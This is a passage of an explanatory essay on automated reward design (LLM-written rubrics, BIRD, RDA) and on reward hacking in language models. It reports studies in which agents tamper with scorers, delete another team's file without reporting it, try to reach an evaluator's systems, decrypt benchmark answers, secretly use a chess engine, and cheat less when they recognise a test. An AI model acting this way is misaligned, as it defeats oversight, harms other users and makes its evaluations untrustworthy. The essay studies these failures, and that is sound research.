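| Judge with a rubric by a language model that had a reference answer | 35.9% |

A language model given reference answers wrote rubrics about as useful as the doctors'. Without those answers, its rubrics were less useful, so part of the medical expertise came from whoever wrote the answers. A judge with a rubric derived from the reference answer also did better than a judge with only the answer, so the rubric adds something too. Some of the gain may come from the test, HealthBench, which also grades by rubric. But in a separate science experiment, rubric training also improved results on multiple-choice questions.

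Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria such as concision and correctness. People who see reward design as a craft would expect this result.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether rubrics improve a judge's decisions. They altered answers that medical practitioners had approved, then had judge models of different sizes score both versions. With a rubric, every judge preferred the approved answer more often, and the smallest judges gained the most. This resembles the novice test, with the weaker judge as the novice, because written criteria helped it grade more like a stronger one. However, the judges only had to grade answers, not write criteria for the next question.

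Language models seem worse at writing down what could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics include "pitfall" criteria for likely mistakes, but removing them left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. They suggest this is because writing such criteria requires anticipating how the model will fail, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a way to train a model with written checklists. Small models first produce answers of varying quality to an instruction. A larger model then uses these answers to write a checklist of ways an answer could fail, and gives each item a weight from 0 to 100. A judge scores every item 25 times and averages the scores. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the program's result counts for half of that item's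 score. The weighted average of the item scores decides which of two answers the model should learn to prefer.

On FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, checklists written with sample answers in view raised the share of cases in which a small model met every constraint from 71.4% to 75.3%. Checklists written from the instruction alone raised it only to 72.8%. The model that wrote the checklists apparently benefited from seeing failures first, as human designers do.

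The title is a little too strong. Checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks, whereas every alternative made it worse on at least one. But a good reward model beat checklists by a wide margin on one of the five. In one example, a judge rating Spanish translations of a greeting without a checklist gave 100 points both to a correct translation and to a garbled mixture of languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the garbled one 0.

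### Answers written for the judge

The checklist experiments also ran into reward hacking. In early runs, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer it was supposed to give instead of the answer itself. The researchers then added the same item to the checklists for all 130,000 instructions, requiring the answer to address the request directly, contain no off-topic material, and use a suitable tone. This is a good example of expertise becoming explicit, though only after the researchers had seen the failure.

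*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which models fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own work to their answers. The fix was again to add a criterion. The paper also notes that fixed rubrics go out of date as the model's behaviour changes.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a sum:

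judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias includes a judge's tendency to favor long answers, flattery and claims by the model that it has met the criteria. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term. A better-worded rubric may reduce some of these biases, but others come from the judge itself and would affect its scores under any rubric.

Nobody can observe true quality, so *Rubric Dropout* (2026) estimates it with a stronger judge from a different model family than the training judge. Both judges grade the same answers every 20 training steps. If the training judge's average rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while the stronger judge's rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.25, and most of the apparent improvement is probably hacking. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount doesn't cause a false alarm, because a constant bias doesn't widen the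 gap. But if both judges overrate the same bad answers, the gap won't show it.

*RubricArmor* (2026) looks for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts by simulating how a model might exploit it, then repairs the rubric to detect the faults in the resulting answers. He and Dragan's tool similarly shows human designers a failure while they can still change the reward. In both cases, the designer or rubric writer no longer has to imagine every failure in advance, but the repairs cover only the failures the search finds.

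## How much human knowledge do LLM-written rewards still need?

When a language model writes a reward that beats a human-written one, the expertise may come from the model, which learned from published code and papers, from the search, or from the prompt and measure of success that people supplied. To find out how much each contributes, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed. This is hard to do by comparing papers when they use different models, tasks and budgets.

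### Six methods on equal terms

In October 2026, researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic released BIRD, the benchmark used in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. BIRD represents each method as a list of settings, and methods that share a setting run the same code for it. They represented 14 methods this way and compared six: Eureka, RF-Agent, CARD, REvolve (which evolves rewards in separate populations), R* (which recombines terms from earlier rewards) and RDA (which judges policies from images).

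Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies in five rounds of eight, except CARD, which trained only four. The 21 tasks came from four collections. In Meta-World, a robot arm opens drawers and presses buttons. In Gym MuJoCo, simple simulated bodies run, hop or swim. In Assistax, robots help a patient, for example by scratching an itch, and in HumanoidBench, a humanoid walks and crawls.

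REvolve did best on every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than the researchers expected given that it used a tenth of the training. The methods' different search procedures therefore seem to matter less than the capable model and the training run for each candidate that they all share.

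### Thirty ideas, four of them clearly useful

The researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, on nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the moment in training when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of the final policy
- summarising the feedback before the model reads it
- ranking candidates by success at the task
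- showing the model the last four turns of its work

The other 26 had small or unclear effects. They include written tips on reward engineering in the prompt, and feedback on each reward term, which had helped GPT-4 in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Results varied so much between tasks that the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit. Opus 5 may also need less help than GPT-4 did, but the researchers did not vary the model, so they can't tell.

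Several of the failed ideas were their own. For example, they expected that trying many rewards in the first round and fewer later would help, but at an equal budget this made almost no difference. They conclude that people's intuitions about how to revise rewards may not translate into good automated methods, and that researchers should test such ideas systematically.

The researchers then looked for a better method by starting from RDA and changing one choice or a small group of choices at a time. They measured success on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods had not mastered. The 24th and last configuration, ERA-U, had a success rate 0.21 higher than RDA's on a scale from 0 to 1. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in how it picks the winning reward. ERA-U uses a model's rating of video frames, while ERA-S uses the environment's own reference reward or, on Meta-World, the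 success flag. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second, and the order stayed the same when the researchers left out every task they had used in development.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing tend to overtake methods built on human insight. The BIRD researchers draw "two small bitter lessons" for reward design. One is that a search with a language model can produce better rewards than people write by hand. The other is that a wide search can also improve the design procedure itself.

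The evidence for the second lesson is weaker than the ranking suggests. Many of the ideas in the 24 configurations came from earlier methods. The researchers also brainstormed with AI coding agents, but they used their own judgement to decide which configurations to build on. They were designing the method by trial and error, as experienced designers do with rewards. The last step added the rule about keeping the best policy, removed early stopping and raised the budget to 40 trainings, all at once. The lead over RDA went from 0.01 to 0.21, but the table of results doesn't show how much of this came from the extra training. The transfer is more impressive, since a method tuned on four robot-arm tasks also did well with humanoids and patients.

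### A model that watches the robot

In Eureka, the language model reads numbers about training but never sees the robot move. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, automated the part of the job that experienced designers consider most basic, which is watching rollouts. Their system, RDA, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 as a *vision-language model*, meaning one that takes images as well as text. It works as follows:

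1. GPT-5 reads the instruction, the environment's code and a picture of the scene, and divides the task into roughly five to ten subtasks.
2. It writes four or eight candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of terms based on the subtasks. RDA trains a policy under each.
3. For three rollouts of every policy, GPT-5 looks at a series of frames together with the values of the reward terms. It gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and describes what the robot did.
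4. RDA keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average score. GPT-5 may reword one subtask, and then revises the reward to fix the faults it found.

The process runs for five rounds. In one task, a humanoid has to walk to a box, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. Under one of RDA's early rewards, the humanoid leaned its chest on the box and shoved. The box stopped very close to the goal, but the episode never registered as a success. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at only 0.5 and noted that the reward for forward motion was outweighing the reward for hand contact.

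The initial reward already scaled the forward-speed reward by the average contact score of the two hands, so one hand could make up for the other. GPT-5's revision scales it by the score of the hand with less contact. If the left hand scores 0.6 and the right hand 0.1, the humanoid now gets a tenth of the forward-speed reward, compared with up to 35% under the average. RDA reached full success on this task within its first two rounds, while its rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the whole search. Eureka's reward, under which the humanoid threw the package, was rated 0.28.

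Lee and colleagues gave Eureka the same model, instructions and computing budget as RDA. They also trained policies on the human-written rewards supplied with the tasks. In the table, *success* is the environment's yes-or-no check, and *alignment* is a rating by another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, of how well videos of the policy match the instruction.

| Tasks | Reward from | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
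| 12 tabletop tasks | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | Benchmark's designers | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| | Benchmark's designers | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Watching the robot added little on the tabletop tasks, while on the humanoid tasks it improved how the robot did the job but not how often the robot succeeded. In the journal version, Lee and colleagues say their main contribution concerns alignment, not raw success.

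No person rated these videos for alignment. RDA selects rewards by how the rollouts look to GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 then grades videos of the result, so RDA optimises something close to what the test measures and Eureka doesn't. Lee and colleagues used a different model as the grader to reduce this bias, but two models from the same company may share blind spots. The comparison with human designers is also somewhat unfair. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them, and the people who designed its rewards had never seen the requirement to maintain contact. That could explain the low alignment, though not the low success. (There is also a slip in the description of the scale. Dividing a rating from 1 to 5 by 5 can't give less than 0.2, yet the human-written reward for the package task gets 0.08.)

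Human raters saw a smaller advantage for a similar system. In *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro watched the rollouts and Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the rewards. Five of the seven tasks were gaits, such as a trot or a sideways crab crawl, which people recognise more easily than they can describe. A video model rated ROOT's behaviours 4.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.56 for the best of the five other methods. People preferred ROOT in 51 to 63% of paired comparisons. Eureka, which saw no video, got the same rating as ROOT for an ordinary trot. ROOT's lead came mostly from less common movements like the crab crawl, where it scored 4.44 and Eureka scored 2.56.

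### The rules in the prompt

RDA's prompts include advice on reward design that an experienced designer could give a beginner. They instruct GPT-5 to reward steady progress towards success, to add a "large, one-time terminal reward" for achieving it, and to scale every term to between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by a weight. When GPT-5 analyses a poor rollout, the prompt lists possible causes, such as one term overshadowing the others or values too small to matter.

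No experiment in the paper isolates the effect of these rules. Lee and colleagues also included the rules for writing rewards in Eureka's prompt, so those rules can't explain the difference between the two systems. Neither system ran without them. Both prompts also include the success condition that a person wrote for each task.

Lee and colleagues tested RDA's components on the package task and on plugging in a charger. They started from Eureka, which had an alignment of 0.31. Letting each policy continue from the previous best one raised this to 0.35, adding the analysis of rollouts raised it to 0.82, and dividing the task into subtasks raised it to 0.84. They credit the jump to 0.82 to visual feedback. But the prompt for analysing rollouts also contains the list of likely causes and an instruction to check for unintended strategies, such as crawling. If they used that prompt at this step,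 as seems likely, some of the gain may come from the written advice.

General rules may not matter much to a strong model. Reward-engineering tips were not among the four choices that clearly helped in BIRD, and Eureka's cabinet reward broke the rule about scaling but still did far better than the human-written one. More specific advice may help more.

### Rewards that fail, and what repairs them

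Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested written advice more directly in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote the rewards for 13 tasks. Nine were grid worlds in which an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and the other four involved robot arms and simulated runners.

They found two common failures in the LLM's first attempts. In *reward flooding*, small bonuses at every step outweigh the reward for finishing the task. One reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps earned as much as reaching the goal could. The agent walked in circles and finished the task about 5% of the time. Most of Booth and colleagues' participants made the same mistake of forgetting that rewards add up. The other common failure was misunderstanding the environment, for example by treating the command "turn left" as a move to the left.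 Occasionally, the bonuses were too small to help.

Wang and colleagues' repair procedure trains an agent briefly under the new reward and computes its average reward and success rate. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns Haiku of reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping is too weak. Haiku then revises the reward, up to three times. On one key-and-door task, DoorKey-8×8, success rose from 58% with Haiku's first attempt to 98%, compared with 2% without shaping and 100% with a hand-written reward. On a harder task, KeyCorridor, it rose from 31% to 87%, while the hand-written reward reached only 29%. The KeyCorridor result is unstable, though, and a repeat with five runs got 55%. On a third task, where the agent has to avoid lava, the repaired reward did better than the first attempt but worse than no shaping.

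The repair prompt also included a written list of three common mistakes. It told Haiku not to pay bonuses at every step, explained what two of the action numbers mean, and warned that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small. Wang and colleagues ran the procedure with less and less of this information:

| What Haiku saw when revising | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward | 69% | 12% |
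| The same, plus the list of mistakes | 88% | 71% |
| The same, plus automatic warnings | 98% | 87% |

On KeyCorridor, the list accounts for most of the improvement, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The other differences between neighbouring rows could be noise. So a few lines of text made a small model much better at revising a reward, which is close to passing the novice test with the model as the novice. But the list combines a principle of reward design, the ban on bonuses at every step, with a fact the original prompt had left out, the meaning of an action number. The experiment doesn't show which of them helped more.

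Wang and colleagues then put a full description of the environment and a similar list of checks in the prompt from the start, and also tried stronger models. Each cell shows success with the first reward, then after revision.

| Model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% → 95% | 52% → 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% → 100% | 84% → 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 63% → 78% |

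None of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Better initial information left less for the feedback to fix, and none of the accepted rewards used an undocumented field or an invalid action. Opus 5 solved both tasks almost perfectly after revision, but every model here received the checks, so the table doesn't show whether Opus 5 needed them.

The automatic warnings failed on the two simulated runners. These tasks have no success flag, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while the average reward was around 2,000. The program therefore reported reward hacking every time, and Haiku removed reward terms that had been working. A person watching the runner would have ignored the warning. When Wang and colleagues replaced the warning rule with one based on whether the return was rising or falling, the false alarms stopped, but the rewards still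 did no better than Haiku's first attempts.

### Diagnostics for a recent model

A newer and stronger model can still benefit from human-written diagnostics. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) compared two versions of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Both could read the source code, inspect earlier results and run short training tests. One also had instructions to look for bad incentives and a small program, written for the task, that measured which actions a reward encouraged.

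One of their tasks is the cooking game Overcooked, in which two agents prepare and deliver soup. The program takes a recorded moment in the game and calculates

g = σ × (reward for acting − reward for standing still)

where σ is +1 if the action is useful and −1 if it is not. The game's built-in shaping pays 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, even one with no delivery value. For a worthless soup, g is therefore −1 × (5 − 0) = −5, and the negative sign marks a term to investigate. This is Knox and colleagues' comparison between two drives, reduced to a single step.

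The rewards the agent wrote with this program achieved the highest task return in two kitchens and a foraging game, beating those from the version without it. So GPT-6.1 Sol, even with full access to the code, either missed some bad incentives on its own or repaired them less well. The program works only because a person has decided in advance which actions count as useful.

Urgun and Gungor also found that it matters who receives the bonuses. In one kitchen, where two cooks must pass ingredients across a counter, the same bonuses led to cooperation when both cooks shared them, but not when they went only to the cook who performed the rewarded action. A designer who looked only at the team's total reward would have seen no difference between the two arrangements.

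### High scores and strange behaviour

All these comparisons depend on a measure of success. Two of the BIRD researchers checked whether high scores meant good behaviour by rating 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked.

The table compares their completion ratings with the environment's own score for the same clips. A correlation of 1 means both put the clips in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The averages are on a scale from 0 to 1.

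| Collection | Correlation | Average score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, the raters' judgments were more favorable than the scores because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the right spot. On HumanoidBench, the scores were the more favorable of the two. Nine of the 67 clips earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

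The reference reward for walking combines an upright posture, a forward speed near 1 metre per second and low effort. None of these terms requires the humanoid to take steps. To show that the reward, not the learning algorithm, was at fault, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One made the humanoid hop along facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. The nine successful searches had therefore found rewards that were good at producing the behaviour the benchmark's designers had written down.

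In the most alarming example, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent human preferences. Someone had therefore already coded this preference, but the measure of success did not include it.

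A vision-language model may not catch such failures, because force is hard for both people and models to see in a video. The Opus 5 judge was also least reliable on the best policies. Its ratings of high-scoring clips differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, nearly twice as much as on weaker clips, while the human raters' difference stayed near 0.23 for both. Some of those high scores were undeserved, so the judge may have been right to disagree in some cases. A search that relies on such a judge gets less useful guidance as its policies improve.

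The judge also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed this and rendered the clips again. They also found wrong task descriptions. A fully automated search would have gone on optimising against these ordinary mistakes.

The ratings came from only two people, both of whom knew the purpose of the study. Their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Two raters are enough to establish that a humanoid hopping backwards isn't walking normally, but finer judgements about how a robot should move would need more.

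### Absorbed craft or a borrowed metric

The results support two explanations of why automated reward design works. One is that language models learned how to design rewards from the text and code they trained on. The other is that success depends mostly on the human-written metric, because almost any reasonable stream of candidates will eventually contain a good reward, and a good metric will identify it.

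There is good evidence that the models know a lot before any search begins. The BIRD researchers measured how far generated rewards were from the hidden reference rewards, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, the distance was about 0.2 for most methods' rewards, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Further rounds brought the rewards no closer on average, even though the policies improved. During the search for ERA-U, the researchers also checked that each new reward scored an expert's rollout higher than a random policy's. All of the roughly 600 rewards passed, so they dropped the check. The test is easy, but many of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues examined failed a similarly basic comparison.

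Some of this may be memory, because the benchmarks are public and Opus 5 may have seen their reward functions in training. But many human designers also adapt published rewards, as Booth and colleagues' survey found. A robot or task unlike anything published would be a harder test.

The most direct evidence about the metric comes from comparing ERA-S and ERA-U, which differ only in how they pick the winner. ERA-S, which uses the human-written metric, ranked first of the eight methods. ERA-U ranked second, ahead of several methods that used the human-written metric. So a search can pick its winner without such a metric and lose only part of its advantage. ERA-U still involved a human metric, though, because the researchers used task success to choose its settings. The rankings also rely on the benchmarks' definitions of success, and HumanoidBench's definition includes humanoids that no rater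 would say were walking.

Each explanation therefore seems right about a different part of the job. Models now do much of what looked most tacit in the ANYmal reward, such as choosing terms, scales and the shapes of functions, and nobody has had to explain those choices to them. People still mostly decide what counts as success, and the worst failures in these studies come from that part. The BIRD researchers expect stronger reward-writing models to widen the gap between the score and natural behaviour, unless the search also measures how natural the behaviour is. That addition can sometimes be small. In RDA's package task, Lee and colleagues included the words "maintain contact" in the instruction, and GPT-5 worked out the rest.

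## Do the methods of catching reward hacking keep working on more capable models?

Reward hacking can be harder to spot in a language model than in a robot. A few seconds of video can expose a robot's bad gait, but a language model's transcript can run to a million characters, and the model may have worked out that it is being tested. Evaluators often look for reward hacking with *honeypots*, tasks that contain a tempting shortcut, and count how often a model takes the shortcut. By this measure, some of the newest models cheat much less than their predecessors. How reassuring this is depends on whether they behave as well when nothing suggests a test, and whether people can still find the cheating that does happen.

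### Lower rates in newer models

The testing company Gray Swan runs AI agents through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which uses 11 environments and repeats each variant of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

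The table combines figures from Gray Swan's own page with others that Faisal reports from the tracker.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
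| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The rate also fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The lowest rates are based on very few instances of cheating. An agent that cheated in one of five attempts at one scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 0.8%. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models means little, but chance can't explain their gap from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't learn them in training. It funds the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

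OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in tests in realistic browsing and office settings. The results appear in Astra's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release). But Sol is a weak baseline. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that Sol cheated more often than any other public model that the evaluator METR had run on the same set-up. METR didn't consider its results a robust measure of what Sol could do.

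Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously. Anthropic attributes the change to uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### The same model on a different test

Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 each cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. On a benchmark that a researcher who writes as peralice is helping to build, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10%. Each figure depends on which tasks the evaluators chose, so none of them is a model's "true" rate.

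How often models cheat seems to depend heavily on task difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants. Thaman suggests that training suppresses reward hacking only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a benchmark with fixed tasks can show less cheating over time simply because newer models can solve those tasks honestly.

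*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an extreme case of a stuck model. A setup error had made one of AISI's cybersecurity tasks impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more, as the argument from weak learners implies they will. Rogero cites a report from the coding company Cursor and a benchmark that both found this pattern, each with an exception for one company's models, while *SpecBench* found the opposite. AISI saw no clear trend and thinks the details of training matter as much as ability. More capable models do seem to hack in more elaborate ways, and AISI points out that the consequences could grow even if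 the rate stays the same.

### When the model recognises the test

In November 2026, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) added one sentence to the start of the prompt in a honeypot on which Claude models cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
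| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The sentence had little effect on the older model, Fable 5.1, but a large effect on the newer one, Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 cheated about 40% less often than Fable 5.1 without the sentence and 87% less often with it. An evaluator whose test is easy to recognise could therefore report a much bigger improvement than one whose test looks like ordinary work.

To see how this can distort a measured rate, suppose a model recognises a share q of its tests. It cheats at rate a when it recognises a test and at rate b when it doesn't. The evaluator measures

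m = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Let a be 7% and b be 40%. A model that recognises a fifth of its tests gets a measured rate of 33%. A model with exactly the same habits that recognises nine tenths of them gets 10%. The measured rate has fallen by more than two thirds, but users, who aren't testing anything, would see no improvement. (The 34% for Fable 5.2 may itself be too low in this sense, since the model may have suspected a test in some of those runs without being told.)

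A more innocent reading is that the sentence works partly as an instruction, because a model that learns its behaviour is being measured may infer that shortcuts are unwelcome. The experiment also covers only one sentence and one honeypot. peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and withdrew the post's original title, which had described Fable 5.2 as "very, very paranoid".

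But Fable 5.2 still cheated on a task that wasn't designed as a honeypot. peralice gave it a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, whose grader had known flaws, and raised the target score so that the model couldn't easily reach it honestly. Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of its work outside the part of the program that the grader measured, and tailored its solution to the test cases. peralice concludes that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, Fable 5.2's low score on honeypots is weak evidence of how it behaves with an ordinary faulty reward, which is the case that matters to a designer.

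Anthropic has tried to measure how often its models recognise that they are being tested. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a second model then scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the audited model privately treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of transcripts reached that score for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed Mythos's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results.

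It isn't obvious whether recognising a test makes a model more or less likely to misbehave. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was facing and cheated by decrypting the answers. Rogero counts two successful attempts and 16 failed ones. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* places honeypots in real codebases and gives models goals that conflict with their task. Awareness of the test usually suppressed misconduct there, but some models took the bait even though they had recognised it.

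OpenAI has the same difficulty. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports the company's statement that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour.

An evaluator can repeat peralice's experiment with any honeypot by running it with and without the sentence that tells the model about the test. A large difference is a warning, but a small one is harder to interpret. Fable 5.1 had a small difference because it cheated in both conditions. A model that almost never cheats in either condition would also have a small difference, but it could be honest or could have recognised the honeypot without being told.

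### Does it help to state the rule?

Telling models not to cheat is easy, but it hardly worked in 2025. Rogero reproduces results from METR in which a model hacked a task in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. Asking the model not to reward hack lowered it to 70%, as did saying that the work would help Alzheimer's research. When the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%.

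Newer models respond better to instructions not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 cybersecurity challenges, in which the model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text, the "flag". Each model tried each challenge under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The first prompt set no restrictions. The second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look up the flag or solution. The third listed the prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with the correct flag.

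Under the first prompt, models cheated or tried to in 33.0% of 506 runs, and all but one model did so at least once. Under the strictest prompt, they did so in 8.5% of 506 runs. A written rule therefore removed about three quarters of the cheating, which supports the view that such knowledge can be put into words.

Even under the strictest prompt, though, eight models still passed some challenges by cheating. Cheating also shifted from web searches towards looking for the answer in the system that ran the test, as Barber and Denain's interviewees might have predicted. Kouremetis found that an anti-cheating prompt *increased* cheating in four models, but each model tried each challenge only once per prompt, so a small increase could be chance.

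The strictest prompt also opens with a statement that the evaluation is "monitored for integrity", so it combines a rule, a threatened penalty and a notice that the model is being tested. Given peralice's result, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the rule. A company that put the same prohibitions into its ordinary instructions, with nobody checking, might see a smaller effect.

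A list of prohibitions also covers only the shortcuts its author has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests this by planting shortcuts in terminal and coding tasks so that a program can tell for certain whether a model used one. The prompts give varying amounts of information about the shortcut, so researchers can compare a rule that names it with a general rule that doesn't. Designers mostly have to rely on general rules, because they could usually remove a shortcut they knew about.

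### The chess engine and "your own ability"

An argument about chess shows how much the measured rate of reward hacking can depend on the wording of the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra (a version before GPT-6.2) plays one game per run against a strong chess program. According to the prompt, the game evaluates "your ability to play chess", and only a win scores. Astra used a chess engine available on the same machine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

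Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short file that defined it as the capacity to do a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file didn't forbid the engine. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, never used the engine and lost every time. Hoang next tried 41 variations of the prompt. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning", without the file, reduced engine use from 20 games out of 20 to 1 out of 10, a drop too large to be chance even with such small samples.

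Hoang argues that Astra may have misunderstood. OpenAI trained it to use tools, so it could plausibly have counted the available tools as part of its ability. On this view, an experiment shows cheating only if the model breaks a rule it was clearly given, and evaluators should write tasks so that nobody can confuse misunderstanding with cheating.

Brendan Long replied in the comments that a system that needs such exact wording is itself dangerous. An experimenter can try 41 phrasings and keep the one that worked, but a user has to know before asking that the system will do what they intend.

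Both points seem right, but they concern different questions. Whether behavior is reward hacking depends on what the designer would reject, so the engine games count whatever Astra understood, just as a boat circling in a lagoon counts without understanding racing. Whether Astra understood the rule matters for the remedy, because clearer instructions help only if the model misread the task, not if it knew what the evaluator wanted and ignored it. The missing disclosure doesn't settle which happened, because a player who thought the engine was allowed might see no reason to mention it.

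The larger studies have the same ambiguity. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope for the task or explicitly against the rules, and doesn't assume that the model meant to deceive. Kouremetis counted looking up a published solution as cheating even under the first prompt, which gave models a web search tool and didn't restrict its use. Some of the 33.0% may therefore resemble Astra's engine games. The 8.5% is much harder to excuse, because the strictest prompt listed the prohibited actions. Some models mentioned the instruction in their reasoning and then broke it.

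Someone taking a chess test would know without being told that they couldn't use an engine. This is close to what Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, and here a couple of words were enough to make the relevant part explicit. But the original experimenter, who presumably thought the prompt was clear, had not noticed that those words were missing. Hoang found them only after watching Astra win with the engine.

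### Finding one command in a long transcript

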